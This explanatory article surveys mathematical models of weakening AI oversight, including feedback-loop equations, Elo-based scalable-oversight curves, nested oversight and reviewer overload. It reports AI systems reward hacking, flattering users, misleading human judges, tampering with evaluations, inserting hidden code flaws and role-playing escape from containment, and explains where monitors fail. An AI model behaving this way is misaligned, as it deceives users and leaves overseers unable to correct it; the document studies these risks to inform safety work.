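# Mathematical models of weakening oversight and growing misalignment in AI

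## The feedback loop and how to write it as equations

Oversight of AI means checking what AI systems do and correcting it. People do part of this work by reading code before it goes into use, rating answers and investigating incidents, and other AI systems do a growing share. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Oversight is the main way to find misalignment and train it away.

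Some researchers fear a feedback loop in which weaker oversight lets more misaligned behaviour through, and some of that behaviour weakens oversight further. If the feedback is strong enough, a small lapse could grow until correction no longer works, whereas ordinary monitoring and repair would contain the problem if the feedback is weak. The outcome depends on the sizes of several rates, which a few researchers have begun to write down as equations. The research group EleutherAI published the fullest model of the loop in mid-2026 and knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of the race between oversight and evasion.

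The question is now a practical one at AI companies, where AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) do much of the work of building new AI. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, they report, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent helps train its successor, passes on its misalignment, and tampers with the tests that would reveal it.

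### The loop, link by link

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a version of the loop that needs no sabotage. An overseer who is tired or out of practice approves an agent's plan because it reads fluently. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. Training then favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less careful still. The loop can arise without anyone intending it, whenever the approval that developers measure diverges from what they want, which is correct action that someone has properly examined. The paper presents the loop as a possibility, and the evidence for its links comes from separate settings.

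*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public repositories during 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. A general rise in leniency does not explain this, because approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the cause. However, they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also have brought more approvals and fewer comments, since a comment usually records a problem. The study therefore leaves open whether reviewers missed more errors over time.

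The effects of training a model against an imperfect checker are easier to measure when the checker is an AI, because researchers can compare its judgments with those of stronger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist, and training made high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the checklist items that the grader had newly begun to credit and asked three frontier models whether the answers met them. With a weak grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

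At the outset, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the frontier models on about 76% of items in science and 83% in medicine, and the strong grader on about 92% in both. This fairly small difference was enough for the gap to widen under the weak grader and hold steady under the strong one, although two graders are too few to show where between them the change begins. The experiment also covers only half of the feedback loop. Each grader stayed the same throughout, so the results show that poor checking produces behaviour that exploits it, but not whether that behaviour affects the checker in turn.

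Evidence with human judges is less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training models on proxies for human approval increased approval but not accuracy. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described serious faults in the reading experiment in an ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The scoring model received none of the story the questions were about, and the model being trained received so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed one of the set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did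 not rerun the human study, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

That incentive has appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and came to believe that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Small-scale tests with users had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

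In the remaining link, such training makes later systems harder to oversee. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has documented the growing difficulty of oversight better than its cause. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. Seven months earlier, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had counted more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade, but judged that existing techniques largely worked well on the systems of the day. Several of those pathways could result from advances in capability and design alone, such as models recognising when they are being tested or reasoning in hidden internal states instead of readable text. A decline in monitorability is therefore weak evidence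 that lax approvals are feeding back into training.

### Three meanings of erosion

"Erosion of oversight" covers several processes, which call for different equations.

One way oversight weakens is through lag, when it stays the same while AI systems become more capable. Reviewers with the same skill and the same hours then catch a smaller fraction of what goes wrong. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe such a lag, where the complexity of what AI carries out grows faster than people's capacity to verify it. They argue that having AI do the checking may not close the gap, because a checker with the same architecture as the system it checks has the same blind spots.

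Oversight can also decline outright without any change in the systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers, describes how this could happen. A model with a record of good work earns more autonomy and lighter supervision, until staff no longer understand what it is doing. Control then degrades "even if the model remains aligned".

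Interference differs from lag and decline in that misaligned behaviour itself weakens oversight. An agent might sabotage an evaluation, or it might merely have picked up the habit of writing plans that nobody reads closely. Lag and decline can both let misalignment grow, but they create a feedback loop only if misaligned behaviour also affects oversight.

### Stocks, flows and equilibrium

The vocabulary for writing such processes down comes largely from system dynamics, a modelling method that dates from the 1950s. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of known but unfixed failure types in an AI system. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. Suppose that monitors find 20 new failure types a month and that engineers fix failures at a monthly rate equal to a quarter of the backlog. If B is the backlog, then

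dB/dt = 20 − 0.25B

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes. The backlog stops changing when inflow and outflow match, which happens at B = 80. Such a level is an equilibrium. This one is also stable, meaning that the backlog returns to it after a disturbance: at 100 the engineers fix 25 a month and the backlog shrinks, and at 60 they fix 15 and it grows.

A balancing loop is a chain of effects that counteracts a change, as the engineers do here. The GPT-4o episode ended with one, when OpenAI saw the increased flattery in early usage and user feedback and began a full rollback within days. The correction depended on the behaviour being easy to notice. For behaviour that is not, Mitchell and colleagues propose balancing loops such as planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

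A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. If a long backlog overwhelms the engineers so much that they fix fewer failures as it grows, each unfixed failure makes the next more likely to go unfixed. The same organisation can contain both kinds of loop, and the size of the backlog determines which one dominates. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) presents a mathematical model of organisations that face a stream of ordinary interruptions. The organisation absorbs them up to a point, after which the accumulated interruptions shift it into a regime that amplifies their effects, even though no single interruption is novel.

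### A toy model

A tipping level of this sort appears in a very small model of the oversight loop. The model is an illustration only, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the share of AI systems that misbehave, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Without correction the share would grow at a rate g, because misbehaving systems pass their traits on. Correction removes misbehaviour at a rate c(1 − x): c is the strength of correction when every system helps with it, and the factor 1 − x is there because misbehaving systems do not help. Together,

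dx/dt = gx − c(1 − x)x = x[g − c(1 − x)]

The share grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The bracket is zero at x = 1 − g/c. With g = 0.3 and c = 0.4 per year, that is x = 0.25.

| Misbehaving share x | Growth, gx | Correction, c(1 − x)x | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.036 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.096 | +0.024 |

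A share that starts at 0.10 halves in just under ten years and keeps falling towards zero, which is a stable equilibrium. A share that starts at 0.40 reaches 1, the whole population, in about seven years, at which point the equation stops applying. There is also an unstable equilibrium at 0.25, where any deviation grows. This is the tipping level between containment below and runaway above. The share changes slowly near this level. Populations that start at 0.24 and 0.26 are at about 0.23 and 0.27 after five years, so an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell which was heading for takeover.

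Lag and decline erode oversight by lowering c, while interference enters the equation as the factor 1 − x. If c slips from 0.40 to 0.33, the tipping level drops from 0.25 to 0.09, and the population at 0.10, which had been recovering, starts to get worse even though its systems have not changed. Once c is no greater than g, any misbehaving share above zero grows. Without the factor 1 − x, dx/dt would be (g − c)x, and with the original numbers the misbehaving share would shrink from any starting point, including 0.40. The tipping level in this model therefore exists only because misbehaving systems do not help correct others. EleutherAI's competing-pools model has a similar asymmetry, since only cooperative AI labour and people do the correcting.

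### What a model adds to the argument

The verbal description of the loop, in which misbehaviour weakens correction, fits both the population at 0.10 and the population at 0.40, yet only one of them recovers. A verbal argument can establish the direction of each effect, but the directions alone don't determine whether a reinforcing loop runs away. EleutherAI makes this point about real AI systems. More capable AI will be better at both evading monitors and building them, but whether it in fact helps to build them depends on what has happened before. Some of the verbal disputes are about rates, and both sides could accept the same equation while disagreeing about one number in it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to working with agents, as they did to search engines, in part by saying that capabilities may advance too quickly for that.

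Writing the equation down does not supply the number or guarantee that the equation has the right form. Suppose misbehaviour spreads only by converting systems that still behave well. Growth is then gx(1 − x) instead of gx, and the full expression becomes (g − c)x(1 − x). With g = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the tipping level disappears, and any misbehaving share between 0 and 1 shrinks. The sentence "misbehaviour spreads, and misbehaving systems do not help to correct it" describes both versions equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence about how misbehaviour spreads. EleutherAI concedes that such evidence is scarce, and that several of the most important parameters in its own model rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments, which better data could easily overturn.

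## How oversight success changes with the capability gap

The toy model used an invented constant for the correction rate c. In practice, c should fall as AI systems become more capable relative to whoever checks them, and the steepness of that fall determines how harmful lag can be. An oversight curve measures this decline by plotting the probability that oversight succeeds against the capability gap, which is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT, 2025) estimated such curves from four games between language models, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do if each checked a model somewhat stronger than itself.

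"Scalable oversight" means having weaker, trusted systems supervise stronger ones. Most arguments for it had been qualitative. Engels and colleagues wanted to move oversight towards the kind of numbers used in nuclear safety, where US regulators expect a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

### From skill ratings to a success rate

Each game pits an overseer (the "Guard") against an opponent (the "Houdini") that tries to thwart it. Every model plays both roles against the other models, and the win rates yield Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A model gets two ratings per game, E_G for its skill as overseer and E_H for its skill as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

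P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, at odds of ten to one against. The first 200 points of deficit lower the chance by 26 percentage points, the next 200 by 15 and the 200 after that by only 6, because the chance is already down to about 9%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves the chances unchanged.

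### From general ability to skill at a task

These ratings describe skill at one game. To draw an oversight curve, Engels and colleagues also needed a scale of general ability, so they used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assumed that skill at a game stays on a low plateau until general ability reaches some threshold, below which a model cannot play at all. Skill then rises in a straight line with slope m until it reaches a high plateau, where further ability adds nothing. Noughts and crosses has such a ceiling, because two perfect players always draw.

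Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, with some scatter among the weaker models. The researchers attributed this scatter partly to Chatbot Arena scores reflecting people's preferences as well as models' abilities. For the oversight games, they used a standard statistical criterion to decide how many of the three stretches the data justified.

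On the sloping stretch, the two parts of the model combine into one expression. Let g be the overseer's general ability and Δ the capability gap, so that the opponent's ability is g + Δ. If the overseer's skill is a_G + m_G·g and the opponent's is a_H + m_H·(g + Δ), the overseer's deficit is

(a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)·g + m_H·Δ

The gap enters only through the last term, where it is multiplied by the opponent's slope, m_H. If m_H is 1, a gap of 400 adds 400 points to the deficit. If m_H is 0.5, it adds 200. If m_H is zero, the gap has no effect and only the overseer's own ability matters.

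The middle term matters when both sides improve together. Suppose the opponent's slope exceeds the overseer's by 0.5 and each side gains 200 points of general ability. The gap is unchanged, but the deficit grows by 100 points, so the overseer's chance of winning a previously even contest falls from 50% to 36%. Oversight success therefore depends on the gap alone only when the two slopes are equal, and otherwise it can change even if overseers stay the same distance behind.

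### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used 14 models, with Chatbot Arena scores ranging from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o.

In a hidden-role game based on the party game Mafia, five overseers use discussion and voting to try to identify one opponent among them. Both sides' skill rises roughly linearly with general ability, but the overseers' skill rises faster. The experiment covered only this line-up, and the slopes could differ with more opponents or with players of mixed ability.

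In the debate game, two opponents defend assigned, opposite answers over three rounds, and the overseer judges which answer is right. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three datasets, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters, while on the fourth, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as capability increased. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' performance to stay flat because they work against each other. The game assumes that debaters keep competing, but capable ones might cooperate to mislead the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

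The third game is a form of code review. An opponent inserts a deliberate flaw into one of 225 programs, and the overseer judges whether the program is sound. Here the opponents' skill rises faster than the overseers', but the overseers start from a higher level, and even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable opponents were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but overseers caught their working flaws about as often as those of weaker opponents. Much of the rise in the opponents' skill therefore reflects programming competence rather than concealment. The flaws were also simpler than those in real attacks, and people would often have found them obvious.

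The last game simulates the containment of an AI system in a written story. One model plays the system, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome after five rounds. Each pairing played 50 times. More capable models did better as monitors, but performance as the contained system mostly changed little with capability. The team's blog post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes performance in that role as rising, but more slowly than performance as the monitor. Rule changes that should have rewarded stronger models in the contained role made little difference. Engels and colleagues note that describing a plan in a story is very different from carrying one out.

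Code review is the only game in which the opponent gains more than the overseer from an increase in general ability, so equal progress on both sides eventually favours the opponent there. The team therefore recommends looking for oversight tasks where the overseer starts ahead and gains more from general ability than its opponent.

### Nested oversight

Since a large capability gap makes oversight much less likely to succeed, one approach is to cross the gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model then checks the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller raises the chance of success at each one but also increases the number of steps.

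Take a general gap of 400 points and slopes of 1 on both sides. Let A be the overseer's built-in advantage, the number of points by which its rating exceeds the opponent's when both have the same general ability. With n equal steps, the deficit at each one is 400/n − A, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

| Steps | Each step, A = 0 | Whole chain, A = 0 | Each step, A = 400 | Whole chain, A = 400 |
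|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

Without an advantage (A = 0), one step is best, and Engels and colleagues prove that this holds for any size of gap. However small the steps become, each still has slightly less than a 50% chance of success, so a long chain of them will probably fail. With an advantage of 400 points, a small step is much more likely to succeed than to fail, and splitting the gap in two raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 58%. Adding a third step lowers it.

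At a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the built-in advantage exceeds about 174 points. For gaps below about 240 points, no advantage makes a second step worthwhile. As the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. Nesting therefore helps only an overseer that is already favoured at equal ability.

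The slopes can differ, which makes some steps harder than others. Each step is easier than the one before if overseers gain more from general ability than opponents do, and harder if opponents gain more.

### Success rates at a gap of 400

Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines from the four games into this calculation and chose the best number of steps for each gap. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the calculated success rate for oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-role game, 10.0% in code review and 9.4% in the containment simulation. In code review, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best beyond it, while in the other games the best number of steps increases with the gap.

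The figure for debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate is only 1.7 percentage points above guessing. With 20 questions, the win rate of a single pairing has a standard error of up to 11 points. Pooling many pairings reduces the error, but such a small margin is still weak evidence about whether the judges could tell who was right.

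All four figures are also extrapolations. The tested models span 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 puts at least one side outside the tested range, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue there without reaching a plateau. The team added in the blog post that success falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. According to the paper, debate is an exception, and its curve levels off near 50%.

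If a chain has to succeed once in every interval τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ), where p is the chance that one chain fails. With one chain a year and a 10% failure rate, that probability falls to a half in 6.6 years. At debate's 48.3% failure rate, it takes just over one year. The formula has no feedback loop because p is constant. It also excludes partial failures that leave the next overseer a little worse than the last.

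### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors better or worse. In the two-step chain above, where each step succeeds 76% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time if the steps are independent, 76% if a shared weakness makes them always fail together, and 52% if their failures never coincide. Shared weaknesses can thus help when every step has to succeed, but they hurt when several checkers examine the same answer and only one has to catch the error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this second case.

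A more serious difficulty is that success means different things in the games and in the chain. In the games, the overseer succeeds by winning a debate, spotting a flaw or voting out a player. In the chain, success requires that the checked model be trustworthy enough to oversee the next one and that it use all its skill in doing so. Catching a model in one act of misbehaviour does not make that model a reliable overseer. The experiments cover only single steps, so they do not test whether a checked model can reliably oversee the next one, as nesting requires.

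The misbehaviour was also role-played, with prompts telling the models to act against the overseer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused so often in the containment simulation that the team left it out. Training models to misbehave would have been more realistic, but many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not retrain them. The reliance on role-play especially weakens the evidence from the flat lines. Stronger opponents in the containment simulation used much the same mix of strategies as weaker ones, which the team suggests may be why they did not win more. A model that had learned to act against the overseer might make more use of its ability.

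Most of the games took place between February and April 2025. Companies have since released several generations of more capable models, many of which reason at length before they answer. Results for newer models could continue the lines, level off or follow a different slope, and the original data cannot show which.

### How the slopes have held up

Later studies support the overseer's slope better than the opponent's. More capable models usually make better overseers, although the gain depends heavily on the task. But stronger models' mistakes are also harder to catch, which is less favourable to oversight than the opponent's flat lines in debate and containment. These studies use different tasks and measures of ability, so they can test the direction of the slopes but not their size.

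*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of both slopes together. Each of 15 models checked solutions by all 15, on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers recognised most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but their ability to reject wrong solutions fell sharply as the model that wrote them became more capable. One large checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a small Llama model but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. If catching an error counts as a win for the checker, this drop corresponds to a difference of about 400 Elo points between the Llama model and Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

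A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean that more errors get through, because stronger models also make fewer errors. In this example, the share of errors that escape detection rises from 32% to 83%, so the number of undetected errors still falls if the stronger model makes less than about two-fifths as many errors as the weaker one. This reasoning applies to honest mistakes, which capability reduces almost by definition, but capability does not necessarily reduce the deliberate misbehaviour that the opponents in the games represent.

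Zhou and colleagues found a strong overall link between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks them, but the link varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's ability. On hard problems, it levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two subjects. The assumption of a single overseer slope per task therefore fails on hard problems, which matter most for overseeing stronger systems. A better checker may bring almost no improvement there.

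Larger and more capable models were also generally better at monitoring the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, a weak monitor of a strong agent improved when it had more time to think, and improved faster when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. If agents' reasoning becomes less readable, the overseer therefore becomes less accurate and also gains less from extra thinking time.

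### One scale of ability is not enough

The Elo model ranks every overseer on a single scale. This simplification is common, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also assumes that accuracy increases with a single number for capability. Several results from 2026 do not fit this simplification.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) compared nine models, acting as safety monitors, with the best performance possible on the information they had. The models fell short by 30 to 49 percentage points, and the shortfall was no smaller for the more capable ones. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but lack of ability clearly did not cause the shortfall. The monitors had to notice that a value was of the wrong kind for its field, which a 20-line program can do perfectly. With one added sentence explaining what to compare, the models scored 99.7% and 100%. They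 had the ability but did not apply it without that instruction, and a rating of general capability would not have revealed this.

In debate, too, the general capability gap does not reliably predict how well oversight works. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. The judge was given either only a defense by the model that wrote the answer, or that defense and a critic's view. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The gap between the two models' own solve rates was 8.5, 32 and 50 points in the pairings where the critic helped, and 8.7 and 13 points in those where it did not.

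Elasky and colleagues found that two narrower conditions predicted success better than the general capability gap did. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part, often summarising the critic's argument instead of verifying it. With only five pairings, this is at most a well-supported hypothesis. The two conditions are also abilities of a kind, though not the ability that a general leaderboard measures.

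A judge who chooses between two answers can also be right less than 50% of the time. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), weaker models compared their own labels for emails with those of a stronger model and picked the more accurate one only 25% of the time, because they preferred their own. Zhou and colleagues also found accuracy below chance on hard reasoning problems. An overseer with a consistent bias can do worse than one who guesses, and debate's curve doesn't account for this because it settles near 50%.

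Other results are more encouraging and show that outside help can make a weak overseer more successful without making it more capable in general. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave six weak monitors hints from a formal analysis of the agent's behaviour. The two weakest gained up to 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and three stronger ones gained up to 0.07. The benefit persisted at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the monitors were using the hints and had not just become quicker to flag behaviour. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that monitors scoring below an agent on a general capability index could still reduce its misbehaviour.

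A static curve also leaves out what happens when a model trains against its overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened the AI judge that supplied the training signal, and its judgments deteriorated more during training than a standard judge's. Adding a critic's reply made the judgments more stable, and adding a rebuttal to the critic made them more stable still. With the rebuttal, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts, not the effects of training. The training results suggest that how fast a judge's accuracy degrades may matter more than its starting level. If so, the success rate measured at a given gap before training is only a starting value, which training then changes.

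### Acting on what the overseer finds

In the code-review game, detecting the flaw is enough to win. In other settings, someone also has to act on the detection, and that step can fail even when detection succeeds. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged negotiations over a used car in which the model playing the seller knew of an undisclosed defect. A small monitor read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but less capable buyers frequently accepted a bad deal even after a warning. A success curve based only on detections would overstate how well those buyers were protected.

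The reverse also occurs, because an overseer that cannot judge an action may still be able to refuse it. The Elo model has no such option. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, built a system around it. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is always a safe default such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers scores them all, and each action incurs a penalty according to how far its scores differ from those of the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of U − λD, where U is the agent's own rating of the action, D is the penalty and λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action it updates its caution:

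new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the operator will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. A violation makes the system more cautious, and a clean action makes it slightly less cautious. If enough caution always leads back to a safe default, the long-run violation rate cannot settle above α, however capable the agent is. In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to α. However, an agent does less useful work when its overseers distrust it.

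The guarantee also requires people to notice violations afterwards. The rule counts an unnoticed violation as a clean action and relaxes. If people notice only half of the violations, the system can hold the recorded rate at a target of 5% while the true rate is 10%. If they notice only a fifth, the true rate can reach 25%.

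## Review load, review capacity and institutional drift

Oversight curves cover only the work that an overseer examines. Even when no AI system is scheming, much of the work never gets properly examined, because there is too much of it or the institution responsible has let its standards slip.

### Load against capacity

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models institutions that must review whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Generative AI makes submissions easy to produce, but reviewers remain scarce. The review load, W, is the number of submissions per period, V, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, L. Institutions can review submissions properly only while W does not exceed C, the reviewer time available.

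Growth in V and growth in L compound. If submissions increase by 60% a year and the time needed to review each one increases by 25% a year, the review load doubles every year, because 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.

Suppose that load grows at an annual rate g and capacity at an annual rate h. Let s be initial capacity divided by initial load, so that s = 4 means reviewers start with four times the hours they need. Load catches up with capacity when

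W₀(1 + g)^t = C₀(1 + h)^t

Dividing both sides by W₀(1 + h)^t leaves s on the right, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

If reviewers start with spare capacity, load exceeds capacity in finite time exactly when g is greater than h.

| Case | s | g | h | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 100% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Twice the initial capacity | 8 | 100% | 20% | 4.1 |
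| Twice the capacity growth | 4 | 100% | 40% | 3.9 |
| Half the load growth | 4 | 50% | 20% | 6.2 |
| Load growth equal to capacity growth | 4 | 20% | 20% | never |

Each doubling of the number of reviewers adds about 1.4 years before load exceeds capacity. To gain as much time as halving the growth of load, the institution would have to start with about 24 times the capacity it needs. Once load exceeds capacity in the starting case, the share of work that reviewers can review properly falls by 40% a year, to 60% after one year and 36% after two.

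Naito thinks that hiring and training usually add a roughly constant amount of capacity each year, in which case any steady percentage growth in load eventually overtakes it. Over a few years, constant and compound growth in capacity give similar results. Load overtakes capacity after 2.6 years if capacity grows by a fifth of its initial level each year, and after 2.7 years if it compounds at 20%.

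There is fairly good evidence that volume is growing. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Naito converts these one-off increases into growth of 10% to 27% a year while adoption spreads, which is plausible but unproven. There is no direct evidence on whether each submission takes longer to review. The effect of giving reviewers less time is better documented. Patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

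A more accurate AI system does not necessarily reduce the number of harmful approvals. If applications to an agency triple while the system's error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half.

AI checkers might relieve the shortage of review capacity, depending on whether they raise s or h. Naito treats AI assistance as a tool that multiplies a reviewer's output by some limited factor, which raises s. But if developers can copy a checker as cheaply as the systems it checks, it raises h, possibly to the level of g. Naito objects that wherever a person is accountable for the result, somebody must verify the checker too. This objection is serious for a court, but weaker where people can check a sample of the checker's verdicts, since the sample need not grow as fast as the volume. The outcome then depends on how good the checker is and whether a sample would reveal its worst failures.

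Inside AI companies, the review load passed human capacity some time ago. Pistillo and colleagues put the share of agent activity that humans review at less than 0.01%, so automated monitors do nearly all the checking. Unlike a patent office, which has to accept applications from anyone, a company can lower g because it chooses how many agents to run.

Naito proposes that open institutions limit the number of submissions per verified person and penalize unusually long or complex ones, judged by countable features such as pages and claims. The penalty could be a compulsory wait, but Naito uses this only to show that the design is possible and does not recommend it as it stands. In simulations with 100,000 sets of assumed parameters, the design delayed overload from a median of year 5 to year 8. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the complexity measure within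 about six years. Limiting numbers alone was enough when the review time per submission stayed constant, but submitters have an obvious reason to pack more into each one. In the example above, freezing the number of submissions from the outset cuts load growth to 25% and postpones the crossing to about 34 years. If submitters respond by making each submission 50% more demanding every year, the crossing comes after 6.2 years.

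### When overload reduces capacity

In Naito's formula, capacity does not depend on how overworked the reviewers are. Rudolph and Repenning model organisations whose capacity changes with how far behind they are. They built the model from studies of disasters, including the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, where the captain decided to take off without clearance after a series of minor disruptions.

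The stock in their model is the number of unresolved interruptions. Stress is the pace needed to clear this stock in the desired time, divided by the normal working pace. A moderate rise in stress makes people work faster, which shrinks the stock again and makes the loop a balancing one. Beyond a certain level, stress causes mistakes and narrows attention, so people resolve fewer interruptions as the stock grows, and the loop becomes reinforcing.

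A simple curve with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Suppose a team with a backlog of B cases resolves B − B²/80 cases a day. Its output peaks at 20 cases a day, when the backlog is 40. If cases arrive at any lower rate, the backlog has two equilibria. The smaller is stable, and the larger is a tipping level like the one in the toy model of misbehaving systems.

| Arrivals per day | Share of peak output | Usual backlog | Tipping level | Sudden extra cases needed to reach it |
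|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75 | 44% | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 15 | 75% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 18.75 | 94% | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At 94% of its peak, the team still clears everything that arrives and looks productive, but it can absorb a surge only a third as large as it could at 44%.

In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, the organisation recovered when arrivals rose by 100% for one minute but collapsed when they rose by 120%, even though arrivals then returned to normal. Variability also mattered. With a mean of ten arrivals a minute, the organisation coped with a standard deviation of one but collapsed after about an hour when the standard deviation was two. Even at the lowest variability in a larger set of runs, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, because an unlucky cluster of ordinary events could make the organisation collapse. If review teams behave this way,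 they can fail while average load is still below their peak output, and the date from Naito's formula is too late.

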